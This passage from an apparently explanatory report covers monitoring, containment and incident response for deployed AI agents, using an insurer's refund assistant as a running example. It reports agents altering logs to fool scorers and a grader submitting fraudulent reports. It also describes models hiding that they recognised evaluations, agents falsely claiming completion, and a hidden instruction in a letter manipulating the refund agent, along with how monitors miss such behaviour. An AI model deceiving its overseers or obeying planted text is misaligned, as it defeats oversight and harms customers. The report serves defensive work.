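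Monitoring also costs money, and the department that pays for it may get little in return. Suppose the insurer's claims department spends ten hours a month, at £30 an hour, reading 200 of the assistant's recommendations. This costs £300, and if it uncovers ten wrong refusals of £200 each, the department has to pay out another £2,000. The customers benefit, and the insurer avoids complaints and perhaps a fine, but those savings appear in other budgets or nowhere. A manager under pressure to cut costs might easily decide the reading is unnecessary.

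Workshop participants noted that organisations have few incentives to disclose incidents and some reasons to hide them. A company that searches its logs and publishes 19 incidents can look more dangerous than a competitor that has never searched. If customers treat a long list of incidents as a bad sign, they will encourage vendors to report fewer.

When money is tight, organisations tend to monitor whatever is easiest to count, such as response times, rather than things that are harder to count, such as wrong refusals. Workshop participants called this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. Rao and colleagues also heard that companies struggle to hire people with the right expertise, which one participant warned could lead to "blind spots and overconfidence".

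Surveys give only a rough idea of how common these weaknesses are. In Splunk's survey, 56% of respondents could not measure things like the quality of a model's responses. The problem is probably more common than that, because a team that can measure quality may still have nobody whose job is to read the results.

### Ordinary failures or a new kind?

Many of the ways organisations lose warning signs about AI systems are familiar from industrial accidents and data breaches. Staff see a warning and don't pass it on, or they pass it to someone who lacks the context to understand it. An important email sits in a shared inbox. If warnings about AI are lost for the same reasons, organisations mainly need to apply what they already know about managing risk.

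Organisations can also take weeks to report bad news when AI isn't involved. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia notified to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 of them, or 71%, the agency took at least 50 days to notify the regulator after learning of the breach. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the break-in to the Medicare portal, though its duty was different, since it was telling a website's owner about a break-in rather than telling a regulator about exposed personal data.

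The opposing view is that AI makes these failures different in kind. OpenAI's technical report partly supports both views. OpenAI writes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and recommends familiar protections such as limited permissions. But it also argues that agents can behave in ways that don't fit existing categories of safety or security incident. The message board is an example. A security team knows how to handle a stolen password, but in June 2026 it probably had no instructions for software that asks other software for help.

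Speed is another difference. Agents went from controlling part of one Hugging Face server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. If a company reviews alerts only once a day, an attack like that could start and finish between reviews.

The record of events may also be less trustworthy. During the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to alter the record of their actions to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. But in the 6 October case, the misbehaving model was a grader, and it tried to submit fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Companies have always had to worry about employees falsifying inspections, and many now use AI models to inspect other AI models because people can't read everything.

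The ordinary explanation is more convincing for the warnings that OpenAI missed between May and early July. The company had more than six weeks between the first sighting and the break-in, so the agents' speed was not the obstacle. It could have had a rule that any unauthorised internet access stops a run until a named person approves the restart. Such a rule requires no new theory of how agents behave, and it would have applied in late May. Staff may have underestimated the behaviour because it was new, but the rule would not have depended on their judgement of how serious it was.

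The differences mattered more by 19 July, when the agents were taking secrets while people were still working out what the alert meant. A better meeting or a clearer organisation chart would not have made those people fast enough. How much this matters to a deployer depends largely on what its agents can do. If the insurer's assistant can only recommend payments for a person to approve, a delay of a few hours may do little harm. If it can send money and change customers' records by itself, the insurer needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on someone reading an email.

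## Monitoring what an AI system does in production

If the insurer's agent can pay refunds by itself, the insurer has to notice mistakes before they pile up. No single monitoring method covers all three main causes of failure, and none detects data theft at a vendor. The table lists the methods roughly in order of cost to the deployer.

| Method | Technical faults | Manipulation | Vendor disruption or change |
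|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | Help to explain them afterwards | Help to explain it afterwards | Help to explain it afterwards |
| User complaints | Detect those that users notice | Rarely detect it | Detect outages quickly, changed behaviour slowly |
| Drift statistics | Detect those that alter many outputs | Rarely detect it | Detect changes that alter many outputs |
| Fixed test questions | Detect those that affect the test cases | Don't detect it | Detect changes that affect the test cases |
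| Gradual release | Detects faults in the deployer's own changes | Doesn't detect it | Detects problems with planned upgrades only |
| AI judges | Detect visible errors | Detect some | Detect visible errors |
| Reasoning monitors | Detect few | Detect it if the reasoning mentions it | Detect few |
| Activation monitors | Detect few | Detect the kinds they were trained on | Detect few |

### Traces

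A trace is only useful if it contains the detail that turns out to matter, and nobody knows in advance which one that will be. For each run, the insurer's harness should store:

- the time, an identifier for the run, the model version and the settings
- the standing instructions and the customer's message and attachments, exactly as the model received them
- every document the harness fetched, with its version, and everything the agent read from its memory or wrote to it
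- every tool call and the tool's reply
- the output, any written reasoning the provider supplies, and what the claims handler did with the recommendation

Wang and colleagues' survey of agent traces also includes the messages that agents send each other. The handler's decision is easy to leave out because it comes after the AI has finished. But when a handler overrules the assistant, the insurer gets an expert's opinion of the output at no extra cost.

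Traces of insurance claims contain addresses, medical details and photographs of people's homes. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even if names are removed, the times and details of an agent's activities could help somebody identify the user.

The insurer can reduce the privacy risk by storing fewer traces, but if it keeps traces for only one run in ten, it will have no trace for nine out of ten wrong refunds. A reasonable compromise is to keep full traces for a few months, let only a few people read them, and keep less sensitive details such as version numbers for longer. The insurer should also keep the history of the agent's memory for longer, in case someone has poisoned it.

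Storage can be expensive for large companies. In Splunk's survey, monitoring cost more than the infrastructure it monitored at 57% of organisations, Pogorelec reports, and half had received a surprise bill for monitoring data. These figures cover all IT monitoring, not only AI. A small insurer's traces would take up little space, so reading them would probably cost more than storing them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the 1.2 million file fragments left on the agents' message board, according to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

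### Complaints as data

Customers already complain, so the insurer only has to record each complaint with the type of claim, the date and the run identifier. It can then calculate complaints per thousand claims and compare the rate before and after each change to the system.

Monitoring an AI system in production can reveal faults that tests miss, as Anthropic found in spring 2026. A complaint helps most when it includes an example that engineers can reproduce.

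People who complain are not a representative sample. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who expected people to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. The insurer can still learn from a change in the number of complaints if the share of affected customers who complain stays about the same.

Such changes are hard to detect when there are few complaints. Suppose the insurer normally receives four complaints a month about refusals and investigates any month with nine or more. If complaints arrive independently, chance will trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. If wrong refusals double, the expected number of complaints rises to eight, but each month has only a 41% chance of reaching nine. Complaints are also of little use for detecting manipulation that benefits the customer.

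### Drift statistics

Drift statistics compare the current mix of cases with an earlier one. They use information that the harness already records, such as the type of claim, and need no right answers. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e) over all categories

Here e is the expected share of a category, usually its share in a reference period, and a is its actual share now. If nothing changes, the index is zero.

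Suppose claims for water damage rise from 20% to 30% of the total, and all other claims fall from 80% to 70%:

(0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) + (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ 0.041 + 0.013 = 0.054

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 needs no action, so no alarm goes off. Water damage would have to reach about 34% of claims to trigger one.

The smaller rise could still matter. If the assistant makes mistakes on 20% of water-damage claims and 2% of the others, its overall error rate goes from 5.6% to 7.4%, which is 18 more mistakes in every thousand claims.

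The same threshold can be too sensitive for a small deployer, because the index takes no account of sample size. With ten categories and 200 claims in each period, random variation alone produces an average index of about

(10 − 1) × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.09

A company with little traffic should therefore use fewer categories, longer periods, or a test that allows for chance, such as the χ² calculation for detecting a changed model.

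*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can also occur in the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback or the rules for refusing requests. The insurer could calculate the index for the assistant's decisions as well as for the mix of claims. A sudden rise in refusals with no change in the mix of claims would suggest a fault or a change by the vendor, but would not show which. An attack on one refund would have almost no effect on any of these statistics.

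### A test for continuous checking

One way to limit the false alarms that come with repeated testing is to treat the checks as a series of bets with imaginary money.

Suppose staff check random recommendations one after another, and the insurer wants an alarm if the error rate rises above 5%. It starts with £1 and updates the total after each check:

new total = old total × (1 + 2 × (x − 0.05))

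where x is 1 if the recommendation was wrong and 0 if it was right. Each wrong recommendation multiplies the total by 2.9, and each right one multiplies it by 0.9. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1

so the bets make no profit on average. The probability that the total ever reaches £20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the insurer looks. If the error rate is 15% from the start, the total will reach £20 after about 50 checks on average.

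The total shrinks while the system works well if bets are a fixed size, so a later fault takes longer to detect. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, sets each bet using the earlier results, and bets little or nothing while they show no change. On 60 simulated data streams with no change, this method raised a false alarm in 3%, compared with 75% for an ordinary test repeated after every new observation.

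The bets are only as reliable as the staff who judge the recommendations.

### Fixed test questions on the live system

The insurer can also keep a set of claims with known answers, send them through the live system every day and score the results. These claims should pass through the same harness as customers' claims, but with a dummy payment tool.

The difficulty of these claims stays the same, so a drop in the score is easier to interpret than a drop on random claims. It shows that something in the model, the harness or the documents has changed for the worse. Tests for a changed vendor model can detect smaller changes, but they don't show whether decisions about claims have got worse.

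A fixed set of test questions will miss faults that affect few requests. For example, Anthropic's routing bug would at first have affected only one or two questions in a set of 200, and one slightly worse answer would not stand out.

Fixed test questions can include letters with harmless planted instructions, to show whether a new version of the system follows such instructions more often than the previous version. They can't detect an attack in a real customer's letter.

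Somebody must update the expected answers when the policy changes, or the assistant's correct answers will be marked wrong. The insurer should also keep some questions hidden from the engineers who adjust the assistant. Otherwise they may improve its score without improving how it handles real claims. Workshop participants described this problem to Rao and colleagues as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it.

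### Gradual release and comparison groups

When the insurer edits the standing instructions, it can first use the new version for a random 5% of claims and compare their error rate with that of the other 95%. A storm or a vendor's outage affects both groups, so a difference between the rates points to the edit or to chance.

Gradual release limits the damage even when it doesn't reveal the fault. If an edit doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, it causes 50 extra mistakes in 1,000 claims after a full release, but only two or three if 5% of the claims get the new version. Comparing the two versions gives weak evidence at this scale, because the 50 claims handled by the new version would contain about five errors instead of two or three. For risky changes to Claude Code, Anthropic now also plans "soak periods", which give problems more time to appear.

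A small deployer can learn more by running the old and new versions on the same claims and using only the old version's answers. If the two disagree on 30 of 1,000 claims, staff can read those 30 in an hour and a half, rather than all 1,000 in 50 hours. This doubles the cost of model calls and doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

Neither method helps if the insurer measures the wrong outcome. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did well with its test group because users liked it. An unannounced change by the provider also goes unnoticed, since it usually affects both groups. To detect such a change, the insurer would need a permanent group of claims that people decide without the assistant, which is expensive.

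### AI judges and rare failures

An AI judge is a model that grades another system's outputs. It receives an output, a description of the failure to look for and sometimes the original documents, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) calls this kind of scoring the most widespread way to monitor language models for drift. A judge can detect a bad answer whatever its cause, if the mistake is visible in the material it receives.

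Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a large company's system produces a million outputs a day and 0.1% of them are bad. The judge catches 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only 8.7% of the alarms are genuine. At three minutes each, staff would need 547 hours a day to read them all.

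The same judge would be much more useful to the insurer, which has 1,000 claims a month. If 0.8% of its recommendations are bad, it can expect about eight true alarms and ten false ones. Staff could read all of them in under an hour.

Published test results can look better than this because the tests contain so many failures. The best judge in *StepShield* (2026), a test with agents that break their rules, caught 95.4% of bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of good ones. Since 8.1% of the runs were bad, about 60% of its alarms were genuine. If only 0.1% of the runs had been bad, fewer than 2% of its alarms would have been genuine. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a similar problem in citation checking. If 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

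### What a second judge adds

A company can send only the flagged outputs to a second judge. If this judge also catches 95% of bad outputs, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how often it repeats the first judge's false alarms.

| Second judge | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Repeats 1% of the false alarms | 903 | 100 | 90% |
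| Repeats 10% | 903 | 999 | 47% |
| Repeats 50% | 903 | 4,995 | 15% |

The second row assumes that the judges' errors are independent. The extra stage costs little. By Li's figures, judging a short text costs $0.000195 with a cheap model and $0.00156 with a strong one. For a million outputs a day, the cheap model would cost $195, and using the strong model on the 10,940 flagged outputs would add $17. Using the strong model for everything would cost $1,560.

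The assumption that different models make independent errors is a poor one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a much cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%). Independent errors would have matched in about half. Some of the 84 may not be clear errors, because human raters disagreed about most of those that several of them had rated.

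Using Jev first and a language model only for uncertain cases often cost less than half as much as using the best language model alone, with similar accuracy. When the second model was one of the cheaper ones, this approach never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Adding a second judge may therefore do more to cut costs than to reduce errors.

A judge can also share the errors of the system it judges. Rao and Callison-Burch cite research on more than 350 models which found that larger and more accurate models make highly correlated errors, even across providers. An insurer that buys its assistant and its judge from different companies may therefore get less protection than it expects. Giving the judge better evidence is probably more useful. If the assistant read last year's policy wording, a judge with this year's wording can catch the mistake,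 even if both run on the same model.

### Recent measurements of judge accuracy

High average accuracy can hide poor results on difficult cases. In one task in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), LLM judges were correct in about 96% to 97% of all cases, but only about 60% to 70% of ambiguous ones. Refused insurance claims that lead to disputes are likely to be ambiguous.

Judges also often miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on clinical notes. The best single judge flagged 29.9% of notes with a confirmed omission and 9.8% of notes in which the researchers had found none. A better prompt raised the detection rate to 85.1% but also flagged 44.2% of the apparently clean notes. On the researchers' artificial test set, the same prompt had wrongly flagged only 6.2%. A hospital should therefore set the judge's threshold using its own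 notes rather than a published test.

A small classifier can sometimes detect failures better than a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly report that they have completed a task. When each detector could flag 10% of runs, the strongest judge found 13% of these failures. A small classifier that used the structure of the run found 72%, although half its alarms were false. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge.

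### How one company made its judges usable

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 AI judges used by MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as unsafe advice or a false fact. They check answers afterwards and block nothing. In six months the company's judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures, but a second model failed to confirm 94% of those.

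The team reduced the false alarms by choosing a suitable model for each judge and rewriting many of the judges' instructions so that only clear and serious problems counted as failures. It also ran many of the judges up to five times on the same answer and raised an alarm only if the answer failed every time. The program stopped as soon as the answer passed, so most answers still needed only one run.

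On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of alarms fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. The share of alarms that were genuine therefore rose from 0.6% to 49%.

A judge could also reduce false alarms by ignoring real failures. To check for this, the team created 570 cases with obvious failures, and the new judges caught all of them. This is reassuring about severe failures, but it is weak evidence that the judges would catch subtle mistakes, such as a wrong refusal with a sensible explanation. One judge was also tested on only 12 of these cases, so its true detection rate could be as low as 73.5%.

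The judges themselves can change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate before concluding that the answers had not become worse.

To tell whether the assistant or the judge has changed, Li has the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of old answers that people have already graded. A change in the assistant can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In one set of tests, Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge. When the judge regraded one of 200 old answers for every five new outputs, the method detected the replacement in all 60 runs. With 50 old answers, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the replacement in only four.

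A few human checks can also correct a judge's bias. Suppose a judge marks 3% of 10,000 recommendations as wrong. Staff check 200 of these recommendations and find that 4% are wrong, although the judge marked only 2.5% of the same 200. The corrected estimate is

3% + (4% − 2.5%) = 4.5%

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) used this idea in a simulation where the questions suddenly became harder, and the idea shortened the average time to an alarm. The insurer still needs enough human checks to estimate the correction, and 200 checks give only a rough estimate.

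### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

A reasoning monitor is usually another language model. It reads the reasoning a model writes before answering or acting, as well as the model's tool calls, and flags anything suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Such a monitor could catch hidden text in a customer's letter if the refund agent's reasoning mentioned it. It would be less useful if the agent had received last year's refund rules, because the agent would be reasoning soundly from the wrong rules.

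OpenAI uses such a monitor on the programming agents its own staff use. In March 2026 it was built on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. It had access to whole conversations, including reasoning and tool calls, and covered more than 99.9% of traffic, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. In response to one case, OpenAI rewrote instructions that had encouraged an agent's bad behaviour, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

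The coverage figure applied only to programming agents, not to tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI also could not confidently measure how many problems the monitor missed in real traffic, according to IT Brief UK. People saw only the interactions the monitor flagged, which protected privacy but meant nobody routinely checked the rest.

Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that such monitors can fail when the written reasoning is the main clue to a problem. Guan, Wang and colleagues add in *Monitoring Monitorability* that larger models or changes in training could make reasoning less informative. The insurer has a more basic problem if its provider supplies only a summary of the reasoning, or no reasoning at all.

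### Monitoring a model's internal activations

As a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on examples they have labelled as harmful or harmless. A high score means the current text resembles the harmful examples.

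A probe reads activations that the model has already calculated, so it adds little computation and can score every token as the model writes it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) warns that this is practical only if engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model. Accurate detection is also difficult, because a security team's legitimate request can look much like an attacker's.

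Probes work well as the first stage of monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier research in which a probe passed suspicious cases to a language model. The combination achieved most of the language model's performance and cost little more to run than the probe alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes as the first layer of the company's monitoring system, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and people.

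A good test score does not guarantee useful alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor that scored a random bad case higher than a random good one about 92% of the time. With the alarm threshold fixed in advance, the monitor detected none of 38 bad cases. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced almost twice that rate. Gao had required at least 40 bad cases and treats the result as inconclusive, but it does show that ranking bad cases above good ones is not enough to set an alarm.

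Long tasks make the threshold harder to choose because every step is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one in the whole task is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Only a company that runs the model can use probes. The insurer would need to run an open-weight model on its own machines and employ staff who could train and test a probe, so probes are expensive for a deployer even though each check costs almost nothing.

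### Do operators need to understand the model?

Some researchers and lawyers argue that monitoring behaviour is not enough. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in AI capabilities must not make systems harder to scrutinise, because this would undermine accountability. Guan and colleagues write that using increasingly capable agents safely may require some insight into how they make decisions.

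One reason to monitor a model in production is that it may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for this recognition. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being evaluated but had not written this down, so a deployer that looked only at test answers could not have known.

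The method does not directly reward true explanations, so the researchers had to check their findings in other ways. Other tools are limited too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long tasks by agents (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Henry still favours reading a model's internals, noting that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied mainly on what the agents wrote and that the published reports describe no attempt to examine activations.

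There is also a good case for measuring behaviour. Researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model without needing to know how it worked. Several of the faults at Anthropic were in servers or the harness, so even a perfect understanding of the model would not have revealed them. Deployers can also measure behaviour now, whereas few can inspect a model's internals.

The choice depends mainly on how often a failure occurs and how much harm a single case can do. If the refund agent occasionally pays too much, the insurer can count the mistakes, estimate their cost and decide whether to keep using it. But the insurer cannot wait for several examples of an agent breaking into another company's systems. Even after 1,000 runs without such an incident, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or higher if the agent behaves differently outside the test.

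For the claims assistant, the insurer's money is therefore better spent on careful measurement than on trying to understand the model. When an agent can do serious harm in one run, somebody should also examine its reasoning and internals, which usually only the provider can do. The insurer can ask the provider whether it monitors traffic like the insurer's and whom it would tell about an alert.

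## Containing a failure, restoring service and reporting it

A monitor can show that the insurer's refund agent is overpaying customers, but somebody still has to stop the payments. Shutting down the whole agent is the simplest way to do that and often the most expensive. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to prepare and practise more limited measures for each AI system. For example, staff should be able to cut an agent's access to one connected service within minutes, without reinstalling the whole application.

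### What staff can switch off

| Action | What the insurer must have prepared | Cost | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Saved instructions, settings and documents that work together, and a model version the provider still offers | Improvements made since then | The old version has a fault of its own |
| Withdraw a tool or permission | A separate permission for each tool, which staff can cancel at once | People do that step by hand | The agent treats the step as done, and closes a cancellation without paying |
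| Remove a data source | A way to disconnect one source and hold the cases that need it | Those cases wait | The agent guesses what the source would have contained |
| Send cases to people | Enough trained staff, with access to the records | Long delays | Staff rush, or rely on the same faulty data |
| Switch models | A second contract, and instructions tested on the second model | Upkeep of two versions | The fault lies elsewhere, and the new model adds mistakes of its own |
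| Stop the system | A switch the agent can't reach, and someone with authority to use it at any hour | No service | Tasks stop halfway, with a letter sent but no payment made |

OpenAI had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore, but that version was also sycophantic. If the insurer restored last month's instructions but kept this month's documents, it could have a more ordinary problem, because nobody would have tested the two together.

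Removing a data source is risky because a language model will usually answer without it. The insurer's harness should therefore hold back any case that is missing a required document.

Switching models is a sensible response to an outage but a poor one to unexplained wrong answers. If the cause is an outdated document, the new model will use the same document. Engineers also can no longer compare today's outputs with yesterday's.

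Some organisations can't simply stop operating when an AI system fails. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) study power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In their hypothetical example, an attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant reads, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. Other tools may reuse the same wrong information, so turning off the assistant would not undo the damage. They favour safeguards set up in advance, such as narrow permissions, a way to restore an earlier version and human approval for important actions.

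Staff also need to know who can order a model to be taken offline. In a sample table in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, an incident commander is accountable for this step. An engineer carries out the order, and the commander consults the lawyers.

### Why staff may be unable to take over

Many fallback plans assume that people can do the work if the AI system stops. Suppose a claim takes a handler 10 minutes with the claims assistant and 40 minutes without it. The insurer receives 1,000 claims a month, and its handlers have 260 hours a month to process them. Processing them all takes 167 hours with the assistant and 667 without it. If the assistant stops, the handlers can settle only 390 claims a month.

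In a week without the assistant, about 250 claims arrive and the handlers settle 97 of them, which leaves 153. When the assistant returns, they can handle 1,560 claims a month, so they clear the backlog in about eight days. But if the insurer had cut staffing to the 167 hours it normally needs, the handlers would settle only 62 claims that week. They would have no spare time afterwards, so they would never catch up without overtime or temporary staff.

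Lost skill is harder to plan for. A handler who has approved recommendations for two years may have stopped reading policies closely, and a recent recruit may never have learned to. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more silent errors than beginners, though the study did not examine lost skill. If an insurer switches from the assistant to handlers who have lost their skill, they could work more slowly and still make mistakes.

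As a precaution, the insurer can have handlers settle a random 5% of claims without the assistant, which means 50 claims and 25 extra hours of work a month. This keeps the handlers in practice and shows whether they still have the forms and system access they need. It also gives the insurer claims to compare with the assistant's. The insurer should decide in advance which claims go first in an emergency, so that a claim from a family without heating is handled before one for a freezer of spoiled food.

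### The first day of an incident

Suppose a finance clerk notices that the refund agent paid £480 to a customer who was owed £120, and nobody knows why. For each possible cause, the incident lead considers which actions would stop further wrong payments.

| Action | Model | Standing instructions | Stale document | Tool error | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw permission to pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
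| Restore last month's instructions | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reload the refund rules | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Switch models | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |

At 9.20 she withdraws the agent's permission to pay. The agent can still read letters and draft refunds, but a person must approve each one. The staff approving refunds check the dates against the original contract, because a wrong date in the policy database would mislead them too.

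At 10 a.m. the finance team searches the payment records for full refunds to anyone who cancelled after the 14-day limit. The team can do this without knowing the cause. The search finds 31 cases, all since the previous Wednesday, with overpayments totalling about £11,000.

The date narrows the search less than the team hoped, because on that Wednesday a colleague edited the standing instructions and a software update rebuilt the collection of documents. An engineer then finds hidden text telling the agent to refund everything in one of the 31 letters. The other 30 contain nothing unusual, so this letter is not enough to conclude that the insurer is under attack.

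The engineers spend the afternoon replaying cases with a dummy payment tool. In one of the 30 ordinary cases, undoing the edit to the instructions makes almost no difference, but supplying the current refund rules nearly eliminates the full refunds. The technical fault is that the update had brought back last year's rules. The insurer has also been attacked in the same week. Even with the current rules, the letter with the hidden text produces a full refund in 40 of 100 replays, but in only 3 when the engineers remove the hidden passage.

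By 5 p.m. the insurer has reloaded the right rules and begun searching other letters and the agent's memory for the hidden passage. The agent still can't make payments by itself, and the insurer tells customers that refunds may take two extra days. The lead writes down what the team knows, what it doesn't know and when it will next review the decision.

The insurer should restore the permission gradually. A repair can change behaviour that seems unrelated, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend rerunning a standing set of ordinary and hostile tests before a system returns to service. The insurer could add the 31 failed cases to these tests, then let the agent pay only small refunds while staff check each one. If the first 300 are all correct, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

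### Stopping harm without destroying the evidence

Withdrawing the permission to pay left the letters, the documents and the agent's memory unchanged. Clearing the memory at 9.20 would have destroyed evidence, much as OpenAI did when it rebuilt the package store and erased its agents' message board.

The Coalition for Secure AI advises teams to make forensic copies, including of the document database and the model's weights, before containment. An insurer that rents its model can't copy the weights, but it can save the model's name, the settings and the raw outputs. It should also immediately suspend automatic deletion of traces.

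Copying takes time, and waiting can do too much harm. Suppose the copies take half an hour, and the agent makes two wrong refunds an hour, each £360 too high. If staff cannot block only the payments, the organisation loses about £360 during the wait, which may be worth losing to find the cause. But if the agent is sending 1,000 customer records a minute to a stranger, the same wait exposes 30,000 customers' records. Staff should then cut the network connection immediately but leave the machine running, since shutting it down would erase its temporary memory, which may contain evidence.

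The EU's AI Act addresses this conflict for high-risk systems. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes.

### Repairing past decisions

Fixing the agent doesn't help the customers it has already treated wrongly. The insurer could find the 31 refunds with a simple search because the correct amount can be calculated from a date and a price. Wrongly refused claims are harder to find because judging each one requires interpreting the policy.

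Suppose the claims assistant used outdated policy wording for three months and decided 3,000 claims in that time. If the insurer kept traces, it can list every claim for which the assistant read the wrong document. If it didn't, it can run the repaired assistant on all 3,000 claims and look for decisions that change. The rerun must use the wording that applied to each claim on the day of the loss, or it will introduce new errors.

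If the two versions give different answers on 90 of the 3,000 claims, handlers can review those 90 in 45 hours, at half an hour each. Reviewing all 3,000 would take 1,500 hours. The comparison misses any claim that both versions got wrong, so the handlers should also review a random sample of the other 2,910. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate among the 2,910 is probably below 1%, but that could still leave up to 29 customers with a wrong decision.

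The insurer should then contact the affected customers itself, since many won't know they have grounds to complain. It also has to trace what followed from each decision. A fraud warning may have reached other insurers, and a customer may have borrowed money to replace what the policy should have covered. The insurer may decide to write off overpayments, particularly if the customer did nothing wrong and has spent the money.

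### Hosted models that refused to help

Investigators increasingly use AI models to read logs, and they need to prepare those models as they would any other tool. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent this record to leading models through their providers' commercial services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code.

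Fortune (2026) reports that these models included Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which Hugging Face said "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of days. It does not report how often the model's findings were wrong.

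Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, it also did not have to send the attackers' data, or the credentials in it, to another company. It recommends that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before an incident happens, but stresses that it is not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A filter cannot easily distinguish a defender from an attacker when both submit the same code, and anyone can claim to be a defender. Providers could verify security teams, but a team would have to apply before it needed help.

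Few insurers have the hardware or staff to run a large model. A small insurer could arrange for a security firm to run one, and agree beforehand where the data may go. Whoever runs the model, the investigators should isolate it from other systems. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used to analyse evidence. The letter that manipulated the refund agent could also manipulate a model used to examine it.

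### How organisations have responded

*When AI Fails, What's Next* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest collection of reported responses. The researchers took 9,705 entries from three public incident databases and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the actions that followed each incident from one news article per entry. The model found no actions in 2,803 entries, and another nine were lost to a formatting problem. GPT-5-mini then sorted the remaining 6,893 entries into 32 types of response, with up to five types per entry.

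An investigation was the most common response, appearing in 2,250 entries, or about a third. The table gives the share of entries with each of four broader kinds of response, as a range across the three databases.

| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Action by a court, the police or a regulator | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system, or limiting its use | 19.5% to 25.2% |
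| Compensation, or limits on sales | 12.6% to 15.8% |
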